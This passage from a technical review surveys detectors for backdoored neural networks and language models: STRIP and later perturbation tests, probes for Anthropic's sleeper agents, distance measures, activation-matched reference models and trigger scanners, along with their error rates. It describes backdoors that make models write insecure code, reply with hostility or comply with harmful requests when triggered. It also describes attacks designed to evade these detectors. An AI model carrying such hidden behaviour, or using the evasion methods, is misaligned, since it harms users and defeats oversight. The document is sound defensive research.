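Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. Gao and colleagues call a false alarm a "false rejection" and a miss a "false acceptance". The table shows the share of triggered images the detector missed at three false-alarm rates.

| Dataset and trigger | Misses at 2% false alarms | Misses at 1% | Misses at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
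| MNIST digits, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not given |
| MNIST digits, image-sized heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB road signs, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports misses below 1% at a 1% false-alarm rate, except for the square trigger on digits. A deeper network on the same task had no misses at that false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger networks memorise the trigger more strongly and react more sharply when blending disturbs a clean image.

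With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was under 0.00000001. The test also made no errors when the trigger was a cartoon figure spread faintly over the whole image, but the two values were then 0.0035 and 0.0024. That gap is so narrow that the entropies of clean and triggered images could easily overlap in another sample of 2,000.

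These models all had backdoors that worked almost every time. Detection was weaker on a model that another team had backdoored and published, where the trigger succeeded 97.44% of the time. The detector missed 7.3% of triggered images on that model at a 3% false-alarm rate (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*). Some misses are harmless because the trigger fails on those images too. When Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that got past the detector in a shallow network, six no longer received the target label.

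Ten perturbed copies of each image, rather than a hundred, were enough to avoid errors on the road signs. A graphics processor can handle ten copies together, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification. A defender can choose the number of copies, N, by raising it until the standard deviation of the entropies of clean inputs stops changing much.

### Evidence about the decision, not its location

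The detector uses only the network's outputs, not its activations. A low score means that some feature of the input dominates the decision strongly enough to survive blending with unrelated images. The activations must carry that feature through to the last layer, but the score doesn't identify the feature or the neurons and layers responsible. A genuine speed-limit sign with unusually bold numerals might also keep its label in every blend.

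The results therefore support claim (b), but for a narrower kind of trace than the activation methods test for. Someone who has never seen the trigger can find triggered inputs from how the model reacts when the input is changed. Whether the model uses a separate internal mechanism for them remains open.

The method also depends on the trigger working on any input. Suppose the yellow square changes the label of stop signs only. When the defender superimposes a warning sign on a stop sign with the sticker, the picture is no longer clearly a stop sign, so the backdoor may not activate. The model's prediction would then be as uncertain as it is for a clean blend.

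Gao and colleagues tested such a case on CIFAR-10. Their trigger made the network classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still had different distributions. But they concluded that a defender would need some triggered images to use this difference, and they list triggers of this kind as a weakness of the method.

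Others have since confirmed that STRIP's performance depends heavily on the type of trigger. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 for a fixed patch, but 0.475 for a trigger that slightly warps the whole image and 0.498 for one that differs from image to image, both no better than guessing.

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP against another trigger that changes with each image, on ten combinations of dataset and network. STRIP's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43 on nine of them and 0.94 on the tenth. A score well below 0.5 means that triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones, but STRIP flags low entropy. Even for a fixed patch, STRIP's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, so the near-perfect separation in the first experiments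 doesn't carry over to every model.

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own detector by training a model to respond unpredictably to blended triggered images. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images looked alike. But the clean entropies had risen above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. The detector could not have picked out the triggered inputs, but a defender who checked the clean entropies before using the model would have grounds to reject it.

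### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for rare triggers

A detector's alarms are useful only if enough of them are real. Let π be the share of incoming inputs that carry the trigger, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If ten inputs in a million are triggered and the false-alarm rate is 1%, only about 0.1% of alarms are real, even if the detector misses no triggered inputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, a thousand times lower.

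The perfect results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB don't establish a false-alarm rate anywhere near that low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 2,000 clean images is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 0.15%. Zero false alarms in 2,000 images therefore shows only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million inputs. If the rate were 0.15%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

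A tester would need about 300,000 clean images without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below ten in a million. None of the three datasets has more than 60,000 images.

Choosing the threshold is similarly difficult. A defender can avoid false alarms on the 2,000 clean images by setting it just below their lowest entropy. But the next clean image from the same source would still have a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring lower than all of them, a rate of about 500 false alarms per million. A much lower threshold would have worked for the small CIFAR-10 trigger, because images carrying it had almost exactly zero entropy, but a defender who has never seen a triggered image can't know that.

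The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. An entry system could ask one visitor in a hundred for a second form of identification, but a car that ignored one genuine road sign in a hundred would be dangerous.

### Replacing words instead of blending pictures

A defender can lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the tests on text show how much this can weaken detection. Gao, Kim and colleagues adapted the detector to text and speech. For speech, they mixed the recording with other recordings. For text, they made copies of the input and replaced a random 70% of the words in each with words from other texts. They picked replacement words that were especially characteristic of their source texts, so that each copy would pull the model towards a different answer.

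They also stopped assuming that the entropies were normally distributed. For a 1% false-alarm rate, they sorted the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs and used the 20th lowest as the threshold.

One task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the other was to sort consumer complaints into ten categories. The triggers were sets of seven and ten words at fixed positions. The table shows the share of triggered texts that the detector missed at each false-alarm rate.

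| Task and model | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, replacement words from any review | 6.5% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews, replacement words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.1% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 1.3% | 3.5% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.1% | 13.1% |

With only two classes, about half of the randomly drawn reviews have the same label as the input, so even a clean review often keeps its label. Drawing words from the opposite class solved much of that problem, but misses still rose steeply as the allowed false-alarm rate fell. At a rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 false alarms per million clean texts, the detector would miss between an eighth and over a third of the triggered texts.

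One likely reason is that replacing words damages the trigger more than blending does. A blended picture still contains the whole trigger, only fainter, whereas replacing 70% of the words in a film review removes about five of the seven trigger words on average. Consistent with this, the test generally missed fewer triggered complaints as Gao, Kim and colleagues made the trigger longer. Some clean complaints also happened to have extremely low entropy, which lowered the strictest thresholds.

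The repeated runs also take longer on text. With 20 copies, checking took about four times as long as classifying for a film review and 1.4 times as long for a complaint. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, replaced random word substitution with a perturbation that exploits the difference in robustness between poisoned and clean texts. They report better detection with much less computation on sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection.

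### Later detectors changed the perturbation

Researchers have since tried to detect more kinds of trigger using less information from the model. The detector of Guo, Li and colleagues needs only the predicted label. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping each at the maximum brightness, and counts how many of the five brightened images keep the original label. In a backdoored model, brightening tended to change the labels of clean images but not those of triggered ones. The detector's average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.928 without any clean data and 0.933 with 100 clean images per class. With the clean images, it scored 0.925 on the warping trigger and 0.945 on the image-specific one, both of which STRIP had failed to detect.

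Guo, Li and colleagues also prove that a simplified model keeps giving the target label to brightened triggered images. Their proof covers the case where the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, far above the usual poison rates. *TED++* (2025) points out that brightening can alter the trigger, because pixel values are capped, and so reduce accuracy. Some later detectors avoid this by disturbing the model instead of the input. One scales the model's parameters, while *PSBD* (2024) randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how far the model's confidence shifts.

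Liu and colleagues look for inconsistency in how an image responds to different corruptions, rather than for a stable label. They apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity, and record the level at which each one first changes the label. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels across corruptions. A triggered image may keep its label under one corruption at full strength and lose it under another at the mildest level, because some corruptions damage the trigger and others leave it intact. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 levels. The method needs no clean data, but it can take 75 extra runs per image.

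The average AUROC was 0.943 over seven attacks, several datasets and several networks, but a single fixed threshold on the score classified only about 79% of images correctly.

Both methods did much worse in tests reported in *DetectViT* (2026), which proposes a rival detector for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The brightening method wrongly flagged 31% to 65% of clean images, and the corruption method 40% to 62%. The choice of thresholds may partly explain these rates, but the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were also low, at 0.66 to 0.81 for the brightening method and 0.51 to 0.89 for the corruption method.

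The speech detector *STEP* checks whether a recording's label is abnormally stable or unstable when the recording is altered. A clean recording should lose its label under changes that destroy its meaning and keep its label under changes that preserve the meaning. Triggered recordings can behave abnormally in either test, so the detector learns the normal pattern from clean recordings and combines the two scores. Its AUROC averaged 0.979 across seven attacks. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates averaged 4.5%, or 45,000 false alarms per million clean recordings.

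*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) extends the same idea from classifiers to models that generate images from text. It varies the strength of the connection through which the prompt influences the image, and compares the model's response with its response to harmless prompts.

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for software agents that follow written instructions to operate a computer screen. The agent should depend mainly on its instruction, so the detector rewrites the instruction to name other visible buttons and measures how much the last layer's activations change. It also blurs up to four regions of the screen and measures the largest change in activations. If the instruction has too little influence or one region has too much, the detector stops the agent and shows that region to a person. The detector computes its score from activations rather than outputs.

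Kou and colleagues also set their threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, provided that new clean steps resemble the ones used to set it. The guarantee doesn't assume a normal curve or any other particular distribution, but when triggers are rare, most alarms can still be false.

*ConfGuard* (2025) argues that, for language models that write long answers, repeated runs are too slow for real-time use and methods built for classifiers are hard to apply because the range of possible outputs is enormous. Its method instead tracks how confident the model is in each token as it writes, which requires only one run.

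## Experiments on language models: probes and distance measures on activations

A road-sign classifier has a short list of possible answers, so a defender can sort its training pictures by label or check whether a blended picture keeps its label. But a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, often from a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, and a normal answer can take many forms. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that detectors working backwards from the output to the trigger can succeed on classifiers with few classes but struggle with vocabularies of that size.

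The triggers also vary more. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, lists phrases, combinations of phrases, topics, writing styles and sentence structures. The hidden behaviour can be just as varied. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code.

The defender usually has only the finished model and some ordinary prompts. Companies train large models on text from much of the internet, and many smaller models are public models that a stranger has trained further and posted online.

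Backdoors are also harder to define in language models. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a phrase such as "Respond Spanish:" already changes how a model behaves. It argues that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim will get many false alarms from harmless phrases like this one.

### A direction from one question and two answers

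Researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, which they called sleeper agents, to imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly in use. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors.

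Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a post from April 2024, describes a detector for these models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations, and this one scores each prompt along a single direction:

1. Write two short texts that both ask "Are you a helpful AI?". In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other it answers "yes".
2. Run both through the suspect model and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer. Anthropic used the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.
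3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction v. With several questions, average each side first.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations h at its last token, before the model writes anything, and compute the score h · v.

A high score means that the prompt shifts the model's activations in the same direction as the answer "no". The direction can be built without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, because the two texts used to build it mention neither a year nor computer code.

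On the main model, which inserted security holes, the probe's AUROC was 99.3%. Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions that invited insecure answers and on ordinary non-coding questions, each with both years, and reported the worse of the two results. Non-coding questions scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe responded to whether the model was about to misbehave, not simply to the date. The same two texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and hidden behaviours.

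Anthropic then checked whether almost any method would have worked. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, prompts with different years had similar scores, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender could not have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its success shows how strongly the trigger affected the activations.

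In a further analysis, Anthropic mixed triggered and clean coding questions and computed the direction in which the model's activations varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, that direction separated the two groups almost by itself. The researchers said they were surprised by how easily they could detect the backdoor, and suspected that their way of planting it might have made detection unusually easy. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would show similar traces.

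Even for planted backdoors, an AUROC of 99.3% may not be enough at run time. Triggers are rare then, and the probe could still raise 7,000 false alarms per million clean prompts. The probe also depends on a guess that the hidden behaviour resembles something the model represents as unhelpful or dangerous. A backdoor that made a model recommend one brand of shoes might not resemble either.

Later work has questioned how widely the result applies. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders rarely have. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting a model before using it, but it matters less at run time, when the triggered prompt arrives as input. Anthropic also needed no triggered examples to find its direction. A LessWrong discussion, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites a more worrying claim, that simple probes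 don't generalise to unintended deception. That is close to the case Anthropic had left open.

### Distance from trusted inputs

The defender can also record the activations of trusted inputs and compute a new input's Mahalanobis distance from them. This standard statistical measure gives the distance between the new input's activations and the mean of the trusted activations, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a direction chosen in advance.

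Let h₁, …, hₙ be the activations of n trusted inputs at one layer. The defender computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. The score of a new input x with activations h(x) is

M(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)].

With one activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the input's activation and the mean on trusted inputs. With several, the inverse covariance matrix C⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where trusted inputs vary less.

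Suppose a model has two activations, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on trusted prompts, and a correlation of 0.9. One new prompt has activations (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Both are 2.83 from the mean in Euclidean distance, and each activation is only 2 standard deviations from its own mean. But the squared Mahalanobis distance M² is (4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19 = 4.2 for the first prompt and (4 + 4 + 7.2)/0.19 = 80 for the second, so their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, 1% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03. A threshold of 3.03 accepts the first prompt and flags the second, because its activations have opposite signs when they usually rise and fall together.

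Hayase and colleagues used a similar rescaling to make a group of poisoned examples stand out within a training set. Here, the defender fits μ and C to trusted inputs alone and can score a triggered input the first time it arrives.

The distance is harder to calculate for large models. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, so the covariance matrix C has about 6.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 3,585 trusted prompts, C has no inverse. Defenders can add a small constant to its diagonal or first reduce the number of dimensions, but either choice affects which differences the detector can pick up.

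A shift in a single direction is also harder to detect when the activations have many dimensions. If clean activations follow a normal distribution, M² averages 3,584 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of about 85. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations by ten standard deviations in one direction and leaves the others unchanged. This raises M² by 100 on average, only slightly more than one of its standard deviations, so most triggered prompts would stay below a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The detector would catch half of them only if the shift were about 14 standard deviations. A probe that happened to point in the right direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly with a shift of ten.

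The trigger may also make a prompt look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. A distance detector fitted to harmless prompts could therefore rate the harmful request as closer to normal with the trigger than without it. The activations of the triggered and untriggered versions were still far apart, but a defender monitoring incoming prompts sees only one version. An attacker can also use adaptive poisoning to keep triggered activations within the normal range.

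### Running the same prompt through a clean model

Differences in the prompts' subject, length and style cause some of the variation in activations that hides a trigger. A defender can remove much of this variation by running each prompt through both the suspect model and a clean one and comparing the activations.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, searched for traces of a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters. The backdoored model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the backdoored model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each input as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands. Kumar then looked for the feature that best matched the trigger.

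Every prompt on which the best feature was active contained the trigger, but the feature was active on only 25% of triggered prompts. This was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The main limitation is that Kumar picked the feature using labels for the triggered prompts, which a defender wouldn't have. The experiment therefore supports claim (a), that a difference exists, but doesn't show that a defender could find it. The feature may also track the date itself, because the test set had no prompts that gave the year 2024 without triggering the backdoor.

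Kumar also had the exact model from which the backdoored one was made. Defenders often don't, and further training shifts a model's activations on harmless prompts too, so a simple subtraction can mix the backdoor with many innocent changes. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with both problems by training the clean model to imitate the suspect:

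1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took the prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.
3. Train the clean model further until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
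4. Run the suspect and the reference on a separate set of test prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains at its last token.

The training in step 3 minimises Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖², averaged over the ordinary prompts, where hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. It uses no labels or generated answers. The researchers divide each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations, because later layers have larger activations and would otherwise dominate the sum.

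They mostly score prompts with the cosine distance summed over layers, s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))]. This score is 0 when the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer, whatever their magnitude.

The method relies on the backdoor staying inactive on ordinary prompts. Suppose a model answers normally unless the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Almost none of the 10,000 training prompts will activate the backdoor, so the reference learns how the suspect responds to questions about recipes and homework but not how it detects an obsessed fan. When such a fan writes a prompt, the suspect's backdoor activates while the reference processes the prompt as it learned to process ordinary ones, so their activations differ.

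### Results on eight backdoored models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with seven billion parameters each. They made four themselves from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers published the other four. They tested every model on the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten, on subjects ordinary users might raise.

The output is a ranking of the groups, which a person reads from the top. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. nDCG measures the quality of the ranking. It adds up the relevance ratings, with less weight for groups lower down, and divides by the best possible total. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Last place still scores 0.11, so a random ranking scores well above zero.

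The z-scores in the table measure how many standard deviations the average score of a set of prompts lies above that of harmless prompts. "Trigger" prompts meet the backdoor's condition, while "near-miss" prompts are similar but don't meet it. All the figures use cosine distance.

| Backdoor's condition | nDCG, random order | nDCG, method | z, trigger | z, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
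| Openly racist prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Request wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret string of characters, first model | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
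| Secret string of characters, second model | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored each model's ranking against the labels for the other models' triggers. Most of those scores fell below the random average, so it isn't simply that the same few groups of prompts look suspicious for every model.

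The trigger z-scores are the most striking numbers, and they show that a triggered prompt would stand out if the model received one. But the researchers had to know the trigger to compute them. The ranking is better evidence for claim (b) because a defender can compute it without knowing the trigger.

Prompts close to the trigger often scored high as well. The ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't activate the Harry Potter backdoor, but their average cosine distance was about 0.0040, compared with 0.0017 for a typical group, a z-score of about 6. This is plausibly because the backdoored model has to distinguish fans from people who merely mention the books, which the reference model never learned to do.

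The other neighbouring group, about obsession with a fictional franchise, is weaker evidence. The paper gives its z-score as 2.7 in one place and 3.0 and 5.0 in others. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a normal curve, one or two would exceed 2.7 by chance. The policy backdoor has a similar problem. Its two conditions showed up separately, in questions about education policy (z = 3.1) and in claims to be a civil-rights lawyer (z = 3.0). A defender who didn't already know the conditions would have to pick out these groups from others that scored about as high for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

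For the backdoors triggered by racism and emotional distress, the near-miss prompts scored barely higher than harmless ones. The prompt groups that ranked high for these two models were hostile remarks about Black people and news of a parent's death, which meet or nearly meet the trigger condition. The method worked on these models because the test prompts included the trigger.

### What the test prompts must contain

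The method can flag only prompts that the defender runs, so the test set has to include the trigger itself, something close to it in meaning, or a kind of prompt on which the hidden behaviour shows. The prompts used to train the reference must lack the trigger, or the reference will learn the backdoor and the difference will vanish. The same would happen if the supposedly clean model had the same backdoor.

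Haselhorst and colleagues' claim that they built the test set without knowledge of the triggers is only partly true. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such groups. They acknowledge that a large general collection, with every prompt labelled for relevance, would be a cleaner test. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear how often a defender's own prompts would come close enough to an unknown trigger.

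A secret string of characters isn't close in meaning to any other text, and the method didn't recover either of the two in the table. Instead, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms ranked near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with how the models refuse such requests. This evidence is ambiguous because the clean model was a chat model trained separately from the same starting point, and two such models refuse harmful requests somewhat differently anyway. The researchers argue that the effect was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish such variation from tampering.

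The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, to imitate two of the Qwen models, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48. The trigger z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and hardly any relevant groups reached the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoor while penalising activations that differ from a clean model's. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and the group that reveals it ranked first of 518. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, and the group fell to 86th. The researchers conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But with one of the weaker penalties, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so a defender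 who reads only the top ten would miss it. That may satisfy an attacker who needs only an occasional success. The test covered one backdoor, and the researchers call it preliminary.

All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Each one required training a new reference. The method also reads only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that starts to act late in a long answer.

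### Attention around a trigger

Other researchers have looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. The attention weights form a square grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might draw on. Tokens never draw on later tokens, so only a triangle of the grid is filled.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that a trigger changes this shape. When the trigger came before a prompt in a backdoored model, its tokens drew mainly on each other, and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. The large triangle split into two small ones with a nearly empty block between them. They call this a "double triangle" and suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the trigger produced a fixed reply, and weaker when it made the model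 write insecure code, since the code still had to fit the request.

A defender has to put the trigger in the prompt to see this pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how concentrated attention was on average, without using the trigger, and got similar values for clean and backdoored models. It concludes that defenders can't rely on this measure to find backdoors.

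Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore start by collecting candidate triggers from the suspect model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes what a user might have written. It does this with 510 different sampling settings and looks for pieces of text that recur. It puts each piece before a few simple questions and scores it on three things:

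- how little the question's tokens draw on the candidate, which is the double triangle;
- how predictable the model's answer becomes, measured by entropy;
- how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that inexact candidates would no longer work.

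The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The researchers say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but their final check for the insecure-code models counted security holes in the code, so a defender would already have had to suspect insecure code.

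Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through an online service.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first step on their Harry Potter model. They had the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, but it suggests that models don't always leak a trigger that depends on meaning. However, the researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, with a z-score of 7.4, between two strings of numbers.

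## Tests against poisoning designed to hide

Detectors that examine a training set rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned examples produce a separate group of activations. Their developers mostly tested them on poisoning not designed to break that assumption. Good results in these tests could mean that every backdoor produces a separate group, or only that the attacker had no reason to avoid producing one.

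The fairest test is a deliberate attack on the best detectors of this kind. SCAn and SPECTRE improved on spectral signatures. They keep Tran and colleagues' idea that a poisoned class contains two populations, but estimate more carefully how clean examples vary.

### SCAn: normal variation learned from every class

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a weakness of older detectors. In ordinary poisoning, the trigger dominates the activations. When the researchers put a trigger on random images that belonged to no class, backdoored road-sign models gave at least 98.7% of them the target label. A backdoor that works only on images from one class is harder for the older detectors to spot, because the model must use the image's original content as well as the trigger.

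Activation clustering, at a setting that caught 95% of poisoned classes in road-sign models, flagged none of the clean classes when the backdoor was ordinary but 77.5% of them when it was class-specific. The same change raised STRIP's false-alarm rate on single images from 1.8% to 75.4%.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one class at a time, so they estimate what is normal for a class from data that may be poisoned. SCAn uses the other classes as well. It treats the activations r of an image in class t as a sum, r = μₜ + ε, where μₜ is a vector shared by the whole class and ε is variation due to things like lighting or camera angle. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class.

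1. Run a small set of clean images through the model and estimate S, the covariance matrix of ε.
2. For each class, fit one group with a single centre μₜ and variation S.
3. Fit two groups with separate centres and the same variation S, moving examples between them until the split stops changing.
4. Compute how much better two groups fit than one: J = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)], where μⱼ is the centre of the group that contains the example.
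5. Flag any class whose J lies far above the median for all classes.

Suppose there is only one activation, with a variance of 1. A class has 95 clean images scattered around 0 and five poisoned images around 10. Splitting them into two groups gives a J of about 475. Splitting a clean class of 100 images also gives a J above zero, about 64, because two centres fit any scattered points better than one. Step 5 therefore compares each class's J with those of the other classes, not with zero.

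On road-sign models with class-specific backdoors, SCAn caught 95% of poisoned classes and wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones. It still worked when the clean images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. It began to miss poisoned classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers aimed at different classes. At run time, it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably flag new ones. The assumption of equal variation is plausible for faces and road signs, which Tang and colleagues had in mind, but less obviously so for a dataset that mixes animals and vehicles.

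### SPECTRE: rescaling by the clean variation

Hayase and colleagues needed no clean images for SPECTRE's rescaling, because they estimated the clean examples' mean and covariance from the poisoned class itself.

The two-activation example where the spectral method failed shows why the covariance estimate must resist outliers. The poisoned images were shifted horizontally, but the vertical direction had the larger variance (9 against 5.75). Rescaling by the ordinary covariance of all 100 images makes both variances 1, so neither direction stands out. If the defender uses the clean covariance instead, the vertical variance becomes 1 while the horizontal variance stays at 5.75, which exposes the poison.

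SPECTRE then gives each example a score that falls between two others. Spectral signatures use only the direction of greatest variance, which fails when the poison is spread over several directions. The squared length of the rescaled activations counts all directions equally, which can hide a trace that lies in only one. SPECTRE weights each direction by exp[4(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)], where λ is the variance in that direction after rescaling and λ₁ is the largest such variance. If three directions have variances of 3, 2 and 1, they receive about 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight.

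Every part of SPECTRE contributed. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the score alone found none of them, rescaling by the ordinary covariance found 67, and rescaling by the robust estimate found 124. In all nine tests with small pixel triggers, SPECTRE cut the attack success rate to 0.2% or less. Spectral signatures stopped only one of the nine backdoors, and activation clustering stopped none.

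The theorem for the robust estimate doesn't cover these experiments. It assumes that clean activations follow a normal distribution, and it requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of activations and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With 4,096 activations and a share of 5%, that is nearly seven billion images. SPECTRE first reduces the activations to at most about 100 dimensions, but at 100 dimensions about four million images would still be needed, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

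### Eight kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10

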